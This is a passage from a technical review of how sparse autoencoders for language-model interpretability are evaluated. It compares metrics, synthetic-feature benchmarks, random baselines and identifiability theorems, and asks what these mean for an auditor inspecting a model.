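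They try 16 combinations of settings and discard any that reduce accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as geography and US history, below 99 per cent. The score is the lowest biology accuracy among the remaining combinations. Both tests include only questions that the unmodified network answers correctly whatever the order of the options. A low score shows that the SAE can be used to suppress correct biology answers with little loss of accuracy on the other subjects tested. It does not show that the knowledge is gone, because the network's weights are unchanged. This is close to a task that people want done, but the score includes no comparison with unlearning methods that do not use an SAE, so it falls short of a task-based criterion.

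Chanin's experiment shows which part of an SAE each metric depends on. He shuffled the decoder, so each latent was active at the same times as before but contributed another latent's direction.

| Metric | Ordinary SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 |
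| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 |

Probing accuracy barely changed because it depends only on when the latents are active, so an SAE can do well on probing even if its latents are useless for editing the network. The RAVEL score fell well below 0.5, presumably because the rebuilt activations were so inaccurate that the network also got the other facts wrong.

### Scores when the features are known

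With artificial data, the labels can be the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 features, each with a fixed direction. Many of the features form hierarchies, in which a child feature can occur only when its parent does. The SAE receives only the activations, and two scores measure how well it recovers the features.

GT-MCC ("ground truth" mean correlation coefficient) compares directions. It works like PW-MCC, but pairs the latents with the known features instead of with a second SAE's latents. If the numbers of features and latents differ, the average covers only the matched pairs.

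GT-F1 measures whether latents are active at the right times. It matches each latent to the most similar known feature, treats the latent as a detector for that feature, and averages the F1 scores across latents. Several latents may match the same feature, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso separately report how many different features the latents match.

The merged dictionary from the parent and child example scores below 1 on both GT-MCC and F1. Its parent latent has the right direction, but its child latent points halfway between the two features and has a cosine of 0.71 with the child feature, so GT-MCC is (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85. The parent latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, which gives an F1 of 0.8. The child latent's direction is equally close to both features. If it is matched to the child feature, its F1 is 1, because it is active exactly when that feature is, and the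 average F1 is 0.9.

The two scores can also diverge. Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents leaves GT-MCC unchanged, because the set of directions is the same. GT-F1 would drop sharply if latents are matched to features by direction, as in *SynthSAEBench*, because each latent would then be active at the wrong times for its matched feature.

These scores avoid the problem of choosing concepts, but they only work on data where every activation is constructed as a sum of feature directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. A design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed on a real network, but one that passes may still fail there.

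### Supervised dictionaries as a reference

Researchers can build a reference dictionary for a real network from labels. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

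The feature for each value of an attribute is a difference between two averages:

u(value) = mean activation over sentences with that value − mean activation over all sentences

A sentence's activation is approximately the overall mean plus the sentence's three features. To change Mary to Anna, for example, one subtracts Mary's feature and adds Anna's. Makelov and colleagues compared such edits with inserting the activation from a sentence that had the other value. The two methods produced the same answer in more than 80 per cent of cases.

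This test can reveal a wrong choice of attributes. When Makelov and colleagues instead described each sentence by its first, second and third names, the features did not approximate the network's behaviour well.

The supervised dictionary then serves as a standard for SAEs. An edit with it replaces one feature with another. SAEs trained on the same kind of sentence needed more changes and succeeded less often, and those trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. For each sentence, the test searches for the latents that bring the activation closest to the target, so an SAE can do well without having a latent for "Mary".

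This flexibility matters because two dictionaries can be about equally useful and still contain very different vectors. Makelov and colleagues imagine one that represents a name by a large vector for its usual gender plus a small correction for the individual name. If the gender vector has length 3 and the correction is perpendicular to it with length 1, the correction's cosine with the name's full feature is only 1/√10, or 0.32. A score based on matching directions would count the correction as a poor match, even though replacing two vectors instead of one could still change the name.

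### Is automated interpretation external?

Automated interpretation scoring, or autointerp, starts without a list of concepts. In Karvonen and colleagues' version, a language model reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the latent. Ten of these are random and four are known to activate it. The score is the accuracy of the predictions over 1,000 randomly chosen latents.

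The score has a high baseline because answering "no" every time gets 10 of 14 right, or 0.71, if none of the random passages activates the latent. In Chanin's experiment, the ordinary SAE scored 0.79, whether or not its decoder was shuffled, and an SAE with random weights scored 0.69.

Autointerp can reasonably be called internal, because the description comes from the latent's own examples and nobody decides in advance what the latent should represent. A latent that responds to both tax law and birdsong could score well if the description mentions both. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks often had workable descriptions too, so a good score need not reflect anything the network has learned. Karvonen and colleagues group autointerp with reconstruction and sparsity as unsupervised metrics.

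However, the score depends on knowledge the SAE never had. A latent that follows a perfectly regular pattern could still score badly if the judge can't put the pattern into words. Changing the judge can also change the score even when the SAE and the text stay the same, which cannot happen with reconstruction loss.

The second argument is stronger if external criteria are those that use information the method never saw, because the judge supplies such information. But this information is about which patterns are easy to describe. A high autointerp score gives an auditor some reason to trust the descriptions of when latents are active, but no reason to think that any latent represents the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

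Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, question the need for a description. They consider a latent interpretable if people can tell which passages activate it, even if they can't say why. In their intruder test, a judge sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. A judge who guesses at random will be right 20 per cent of the time.

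The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from a small language model and averaged 65 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents correlated with theirs (0.84), so a language model can probably replace people for most of this testing. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged only 27 per cent. The test removes the risk that a badly written description lowers a good latent's score, but the result still depends on the judge.

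A faster version replaces the judge with a small model that turns each passage into a vector. It checks whether a passage is more similar, on average, to others in its own group (activating or not) than to those in the other group. The silhouette makes the same comparison using distances. This version applies an internal index to vectors from outside the SAE, so the result combines internal and external information. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human scores, possibly because the small model gives too little weight to the tokens on which the latent is active.

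*SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) checks whether latents with similar descriptions tend to be active together.

### Concepts chosen by people

The objection that class labels need not match clusters applies to most of these metrics. Part of the problem is that the labels cover few latents. With k = 1, the 35 probing tasks in *SAEBench* test at most 35 latents, or about one in 1,900 in an SAE with 65,536. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that label-based metrics cover only a small part of what a language model represents.

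The labelled concepts may also not be units that the network uses. Chanin gives the example of "is the letter L", which a network might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. A faithful SAE would then have two latents and would do worse at k = 1 than an SAE that merged them. A small network may not represent a concept clearly. Karvonen and colleagues found different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B for the metrics that rely on labels, and they suspect that the smaller model represents professions and spelling less well. In such cases, a low score may reflect the network more than the SAE.

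Makelov and colleagues reply that people choose these attributes because they want to understand and control them. This is a good answer for oversight. An auditor who asks whether a model gives worse advice to one group of users starts with a human concept. If the network spreads that concept over forty latents, the SAE may be faithful, but the auditor still has to find all forty. A low score correctly reflects that difficulty, even if it is an unfair measure of how well the SAE describes the network.

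A supervised reference helps distinguish these two readings. If a supervised method can isolate the concept in the same activations and the SAE can't, the problem is with the SAE. If neither can, the network may not represent the concept separately, and choosing another SAE is unlikely to help.

The reply is weaker for a hidden behaviour that is not on any list. An auditor who uses label-based scores in that case must assume that an SAE that isolates professions, letters and capital cities will also isolate the behaviour.

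## Do the metrics agree with each other and with known features?

Scores for SAEs often conflict, which makes it hard to choose one. Karvonen and colleagues found this when they scored their collection of more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics: loss recovered, autointerp, absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, unlearning, and the two deletion metrics, SCR and TPP. The collection covers seven designs, dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 levels from 20 to 1,000. Experiments on artificial data, where the features are known, help show which scores to trust.

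### Seven designs on eight metrics

When L0 is below 100, BatchTopK scores highest on loss recovered, followed in order by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-anneal and the original ReLU design. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens get more active latents than others. When L0 is between 100 and 500, most of the differences disappear, although p-anneal and ReLU still score lower.

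The Matryoshka SAE is fifth in this order, yet it leads on five of the eight metrics when L0 is between 40 and 200: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. It often loses its lead when L0 is above 200.

A Matryoshka SAE arranges its latents in nested sets, such as the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and all 32,768. Training requires each set to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it:

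loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. This changes the result in the parent and child example, where merging the two features carried no penalty. Suppose the smallest set contains the parent's latent but not the child's. When both features are present, the merged dictionary leaves the parent latent off, so the small set reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. The faithful dictionary turns the parent latent on, which reduces the error to 1. Averaged over all inputs, the small set's error is 0.20 for the merged dictionary and 0.10 for the faithful one, so training now favours the faithful one. The disadvantage is that the overall reconstruction gets worse, because the full set of latents is no longer trained for that alone.

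The rankings of other designs also change with the metric. P-anneal does better than Gated on absorption but worse on loss recovered. ReLU has the lowest scores on loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 do best of all when a probe can use only one latent.

Dictionary size has mixed effects too. Larger dictionaries generally improve loss recovered and autointerp in every design, but they make absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores also fall with size for most designs but generally rise for Matryoshka. Larger dictionaries still did worse when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted latents, so the fall does not seem to occur just because deleting 20 latents removes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that a larger dictionary splits one concept among several narrow latents.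 They also trained every SAE on the same amount of data, so the larger ones may have been less fully trained.

No single L0 is best for every metric either. Low values often improve autointerp scores, while high values improve loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and TPP. RAVEL and TPP do best above 400, well outside the range that researchers normally use. Sparse probing and SCR tend to do best at values in between. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, but they decline to combine the eight metrics into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

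### Reconstruction and known features

When two metrics disagree about a real language model, there is no independent way to tell which is right. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compared five SAE designs on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are known. They gave each SAE 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, reasoning that a language model also has more features than an SAE has latents. They trained five SAEs of each design at every L0 level they tested between 15 and 45.

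Better reconstruction did not go with better recovery of the known features. Matryoshka SAEs had poor explained variance but the best GT-MCC and GT-F1, which measure how well the latents match the known features in direction and timing. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but recovered the features poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were in between on both.

Matching Pursuit chooses its latents one at a time. It picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. To find out why this fails, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlap more. As the overlap grew, explained variance fell for the other designs but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though Matching Pursuit got worse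 at recovering the features. This is probably because, when directions overlap, some latent will partly fit almost any leftover error, even if the feature it represents is absent.

This pattern persisted across changes in how often features occur, how strongly they correlate and how deep the hierarchies go. But when the strength of each feature varied widely, the standard SAE had the highest GT-MCC. About two thirds of the features in this dataset belong to hierarchies, which Matryoshka SAEs are designed to handle, so their lead may be smaller where hierarchies are rarer.

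An experiment without hierarchies fits this explanation. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 independent features, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. Matryoshka had no advantage over BatchTopK in this experiment.

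Realistic data would not necessarily make recovery harder, although Korznikov and colleagues argue that it would because real features are correlated. Features are easier to separate when they have more dimensions to share. Korznikov and colleagues' data has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or five dimensions each, while *SynthSAEBench* has about 23 dimensions per active feature and real networks have thousands of dimensions in total. Their task was still possible, since TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features when all were equally common, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 in the same condition.

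The best SAE in *SynthSAEBench* detected features with an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regressions trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974.

### How much a score changes by chance

A difference between two SAEs means little if scoring the same SAE twice produces a difference of the same size. Chanin measured this variation by running six of the metrics five times each, with different random seeds, on one 65,000-latent SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

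If s is the standard deviation of a metric's score, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of s√2. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of s, the threshold for 95 per cent confidence is higher than usual:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
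| RAVEL, Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 10 deletions, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the score itself. The other metrics can at least detect large differences. For example, Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs lead on SCR and absorption by 30 to 40 per cent. The SCR lead is probably too large to come from this kind of noise.

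### Which metrics track the known features

A metric can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore built artificial versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR on the *SynthSAEBench* data. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. He scored 35 SAEs (five designs at seven L0 levels each) and compared their ranking on each metric with their ranking on GT-MCC and GT-F1. Autointerp and RAVEL need real language, so he could not test them this way.

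| Metric | Rank correlation with GT-MCC | Rank correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, k = 1 | +0.48 | +0.47 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents | +0.60 | −0.49 |
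| SCR, 10 latents | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing has the best record, but it gives nearly all good SAEs the same score. For single features with k = 16, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR depends heavily on the number of deletions. Its correlation with GT-MCC is positive up to about 20 deletions, the number Karvonen and colleagues use for their main results, and strongly negative at 500. Even with 10 deletions, a perfect dictionary, whose latents were exact copies of 4,096 known features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because it needs only one or two latents to represent the unwanted concept, so the remaining deletions remove something else. That would do much more damage with 500 deletions.

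TPP also failed a negative control. Chanin included tasks about rare features that these SAEs were too small to cover. A good metric should not track overall quality on those tasks, but TPP with 10 deletions correlated at +0.42 with GT-MCC on them, compared with −0.03 on features the SAEs could cover.

These correlations warrant caution because Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either GT-MCC or GT-F1, and the two often favour different SAEs. As L0 rises, GT-MCC stays level or increases, while GT-F1 falls for most designs because latents become active when their features are absent. A score that simply rises or falls with L0 could therefore pass by tracking one of them. The Ratkowsky–Lance index similarly looked accurate because it drifted with the number of groups. Comparing only SAEs with the same L0 would be a stricter test.

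The results also depend on the artificial data. Chanin repeated the test on three modified datasets with five trained SAEs each. SCR's correlations with GT-MCC were +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10, which he cites as evidence that SCR is unreliable. But sparse probing's correlations also varied (+0.90, 0.00 and +1.00), and he attributes the zero to an irregular relationship between GT-MCC and L0 in that dataset. With only five SAEs, a change in the ranking of one or two can shift the correlation a lot, so neither set of figures is strong evidence. The perfect dictionary's low SCR score is a better reason to distrust SCR.

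### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers often compare an SAE with a slightly modified version of the same design. Chanin studied how the metrics perform in such comparisons using two sets of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One set contained four very different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at an L0 of 50 and 100). The other contained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested sets each training step used, from one to four. He trained each variant three times.

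The average rank correlation between two metrics was +0.44 on the very different SAEs but only +0.08, or almost no agreement, on the similar ones. Even sparse probing's rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 disagreed, with a correlation of −0.4. The averages are rough because each ranking contains only four SAEs and the calculation counts versions of the same metric separately.

Low agreement could mean that the metrics measure different qualities, or that the SAEs hardly differ and their order is due to chance. To distinguish these explanations, Chanin divided the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between training runs of the same variant, and fluctuations within a run. In simulations with pure noise, differences between variants made up more than 20 per cent of the total variation less than once in a thousand trials.

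Only seven of 34 metrics passed that threshold. Four measure reconstruction or the share of latents that are alive, and the other three are sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5 and RAVEL's Disentangle score. For ordinary sparse probing at k = 1, differences between variants accounted for 5 per cent of the variation and differences between training runs for 71 per cent, so choosing a variant by that score would mostly mean choosing a lucky training run.

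Chance therefore explains much of the disagreement, but this doesn't show that the other 27 metrics are bad, because no one knows whether the four variants differ in quality. If they don't, a metric that finds no difference is correct.

Passing the threshold doesn't prove that a metric is good either. Reconstruction error separates SAEs better than any of the label-based metrics, and it put the four variants in the same order in all three sets of training runs. The variant with the fewest nested sets, which is the closest to an ordinary SAE, came first each time. Results from *SynthSAEBench* give some reason to suspect that this order is wrong. Chanin himself points out that a completely arbitrary function of the latents could be both repeatable and good at telling SAEs apart.

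### Should scores rise during training?

Chanin also expects a good metric to improve while an SAE trains. He scored the four very different SAEs at 27 points over 1.5 billion tokens of training. With 500 deletions, both TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs, and SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even with 10 deletions. Selecting SAEs by these scores would therefore favour one whose training had stopped early.

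The expectation that scores improve with training holds only if training improves the property being measured. Training lowers the loss, and absorption can lower it too, so an SAE could absorb more features late in training. A valid absorption score should then get worse, so a falling score may correctly reflect a worse SAE.

A decline during training is not enough to dismiss a metric. TPP with 500 deletions declines, yet it has a correlation of +0.60 with GT-MCC on known features. The case against SCR with 500 deletions is stronger because it also correlates negatively with both measures of feature recovery, GT-MCC and GT-F1. Researchers could use artificial data to test directly whether recovery ever declines, by measuring GT-MCC and GT-F1 at many points in training.

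### SAEs with random parts

Clustering researchers can test a method on points that contain no groups. Similar experiments for SAEs put randomness into either the SAE or the network.

Korznikov and colleagues trained three versions of SAEs, each with one part held at or near random values. In the first, they froze the decoder's directions at random values, and in the second, they froze the encoder's weights. In the third, they let the decoder learn but kept each latent's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

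| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL, Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But these scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline does as well as the trained SAE on every metric. In 30 comparisons across three layers of two language models, the trained SAE was significantly better 30 times on explained variance, 21 times on probing and 20 times on RAVEL. With only three runs of each SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the scores are equal.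 In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, every version had a RAVEL score between 0.49 and 0.51, about what a method gets if it changes nothing, so the equal scores there show only that none of the SAEs worked on this test.

The baselines also differ in how much they can still learn. With a random decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active. Sparse probing and autointerp depend only on that, as Chanin's shuffled decoder showed, so this baseline unsurprisingly does well on probing. The random encoder is a better control for these two metrics, and the gap between it and the trained SAE is wider. The random encoder's probing score of 0.64 is about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from the network's raw activations. Only about 30 per cent of its latents had an autointerp score above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

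The decoder that stays near its random start needs a closer look, because it does well on RAVEL and nearly matches the trained SAE on autointerp, with 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within a latent's permitted range is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This applies to exact alignment. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has a component of length

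√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

that can point anywhere at right angles to the start. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, which is far from random in 2,304 dimensions. When the limit was 0.95, the free component shrank to 0.31, yet the RAVEL score only fell to 0.68. So a high RAVEL score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, but these results don't show that it can come from directions with no learned component.

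Chanin ran a cleaner comparison between a completely random SAE and an ordinary one with the same L0. The random SAE scored lower on all six metrics. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, SCR and TPP fell to about zero, and sparse probing with five latents fell from 0.86 to 0.74. The metrics do detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but without the random baseline, readers could easily mistake a probing score of 0.74 for a modest success.

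One could defend SAEs by arguing that groups of latents represent features together, even if single latents do not. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people name and edit latents one at a time, and that with five latents the best baseline still came within 3 to 8 per cent of the trained SAE. Their first point is a good one for an auditor who relies on the names of individual latents. They present the results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs in general, and suggest that a new design should clearly beat these baselines before anyone credits it with finding features.

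### SAEs trained on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of random and trained networks. The scores for descriptions of latents were often similar for the two kinds of network, and so were reconstruction scores such as explained variance. Loss recovered doesn't help distinguish them, because a random network predicts text so badly that replacing its activations makes little difference to its loss.

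Other experiments, cited by Heap and colleagues, have found clearer gaps between trained and random networks. In one, autointerp distinguished trained from random single-layer language models. In another, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure a random network gets from text may be missing in chess, where an important concept such as a fork need not be rare. How demanding the random-network control is may therefore depend on the data.

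They also found that the entropy of the tokens on which a latent is active better distinguishes trained networks from random ones. A latent that responds only to "the" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained networks, the average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents there represent more abstract properties. In random networks it tended to stay low, which suggests that most of their latents simply detected particular tokens.

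High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, because latents from the control run on random noise also had high entropy, despite their poor descriptions. Low entropy can identify latents that only detect tokens, and low autointerp scores can identify latents that follow no describable pattern. An SAE has to do well on both scores to pass both controls. However, Heap and colleagues treat entropy as a preliminary measure and sampled only 100 latents from each SAE.

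## Does the lesson from clustering carry over to learned features?

The results for SAEs resemble those for clustering. Scores computed from the activations alone favour the designs that optimise them, and a good score can go with poor recovery of the known features. But similar results can have different causes, so the comparison needs an argument behind it:

1. An internal score assumes that the data has a certain kind of structure.
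2. Many different results can score about equally well on it.
3. Labels pick out one structure among several.
4. So neither an internal score nor agreement with labels is enough to show that a method has found what an overseer needs.

Most of the lesson from clustering holds for learned features, with two qualifications. Sparsity can rule out many rival results, at least in theory. Researchers can also change a network and run it again, which gives them evidence that a fixed set of points can't provide.

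### What the loss assumes

The silhouette assumes compact, well-separated groups, while an SAE's loss assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The SAE's assumption rests on the superposition hypothesis, which several researchers challenged in October and November 2026.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) examines neurons, the individual units in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles", and estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related functions. The paper attributes many apparent mixtures to neurons extending what they already detect. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If most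 neurons are like this, researchers can study them without training a second model to untangle them.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. A judge model using written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, when the alternative was random text. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents.

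How sparse that is depends on whether one measures the share of neurons or their number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. These counts cover all layers, so they are not comparable with the L0 of an SAE, which describes one layer. A different limit on the loss would give different counts.

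The same study found that some of the neurons' apparent selectivity can come from the model's router. In a mixture-of-experts model, like the one Tigges and colleagues used, the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. In two such models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, and sorting them with k-means instead gave almost the same result. The study did not include this check for the Qwen model.

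Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the general form of the SAE's assumption may still hold. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that an active neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the running total that later layers read. That total is therefore still partly a sum of directions from a very large set. A low reconstruction loss does not settle the two questions in dispute, which are whether researchers have to learn the directions or can read them from the network's weights, and how few of them matter at once.

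### Rival results with the same score

The clearest evidence that different results can fit equally well comes from research on disentangled representations. Researchers try to describe data, usually images, with a few numbers that each track one factor, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that learning such representations without supervision is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data.

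A simple case shows why. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each follow a standard bell curve. Now define

y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These two numbers are also independent and follow standard bell curves. Since z₁ and z₂ can be calculated from them, a model built on y₁ and y₂ can produce exactly the same images with the same probabilities. But each of its numbers mixes both factors. A method given only the images cannot determine which pair is the original. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any smooth distribution of independent factors. This is more relevant to the auditor's problem than Kleinberg's theorem is, because it concerns which of two results is right.

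The theorem leaves open whether methods succeed in practice, where real data may have helpful structure. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, using six methods, six settings of each and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random seed. Scores that need no labels, including reconstruction error, did not consistently identify the better models.

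They also chose a setting on one dataset, where labels were available, and used it on another. They measured how often this setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model. A random choice would do so about half the time.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

An auditor who relies on label-based scores to choose an SAE for finding a hidden behaviour takes a similar risk. The figures may be somewhat pessimistic, since each choice relied on a single seed and averaging over seeds would have reduced the noise. But averaging would not help anyone tell a good training run from a bad one on the new dataset.

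### What sparsity rules out

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the point to autoencoders in general. Remixing the encoder's output in any reversible way leaves the reconstruction loss unchanged if the decoder undoes the remixing. But an SAE's latents also have to be sparse, and most remixing makes them less sparse.

Suppose two features have perpendicular directions u and v and never occur together. A dictionary containing u and v needs one active latent per input. A dictionary containing (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 can rebuild the same activations, but it needs two active latents per input, and the sum of the latents' absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. The loss is therefore lower with the original features, although both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly.

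This is why there are theorems about when sparse data has only one solution. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, cited here as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025), gives a classical condition in terms of the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If

spark > 2m

then no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most m directions. The proof is short. Subtracting one description from the other would leave a combination of at most 2m directions that adds up to zero, and the condition says that no such combination exists. Unfortunately, computing the spark is NP-hard, so nobody can check it for a large dictionary.

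The condition also assumes the dictionary is known, whereas an SAE has to learn it. Theorems that cover learning need stronger assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assumes, among other things, that each data point contains a limited number of features and that feature directions are nearly perpendicular. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes two recent recovery proofs, one that needs extreme sparsity and another that replaces the real loss with an approximation.

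Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, look for conditions closer to practice under which two training runs must give nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same latents on each input. The second requirement is needed because, as they prove, some dictionaries allow two encoders to reconstruct equally well while activating different latents.

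Their positive theorem requires low reconstruction error on practically every input. It also requires that the dictionary roughly preserve lengths,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D is the dictionary and z is any set of latent values that uses only the latents active on some pair of real inputs. Checking only combinations that occur makes the condition possible to estimate, unlike the spark. Finally, the latents must occur in varied enough combinations. For example, every latent must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share.

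A faithful dictionary for a parent and child feature fails this last requirement of Song and colleagues' theorem, but the merged dictionary can meet it because its two latents are never active together. The theorem may therefore guarantee that training runs agree only for the merged dictionary, which is the wrong one.

Nelson and colleagues also tested four designs on artificial data and on Pythia-160M. AbsTopK is a TopK SAE that allows negative values. The iSAE adds a penalty for distorting lengths, and iSAE-ME also has an encoder that refines its output in five steps. Agreement is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching.

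| Design | Error, artificial data | Agreement, artificial data | Error, Pythia | Agreement, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, which was a sparse sum of known directions, the most accurate SAE was almost identical from run to run, but on Pythia the most accurate SAE varied the most between runs. With 40 latents active per input, an agreement of 0.375 means that two runs shared only about 22 of them. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the training process, which may not find the best solution even if there is only one. Whatever the cause, training still produces the rival results that theory can exclude. Sparse probing, which uses labels, did not separate these designs either, as their scores on Pythia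 were all between 0.906 and 0.909.

### Better predictions from less readable topics

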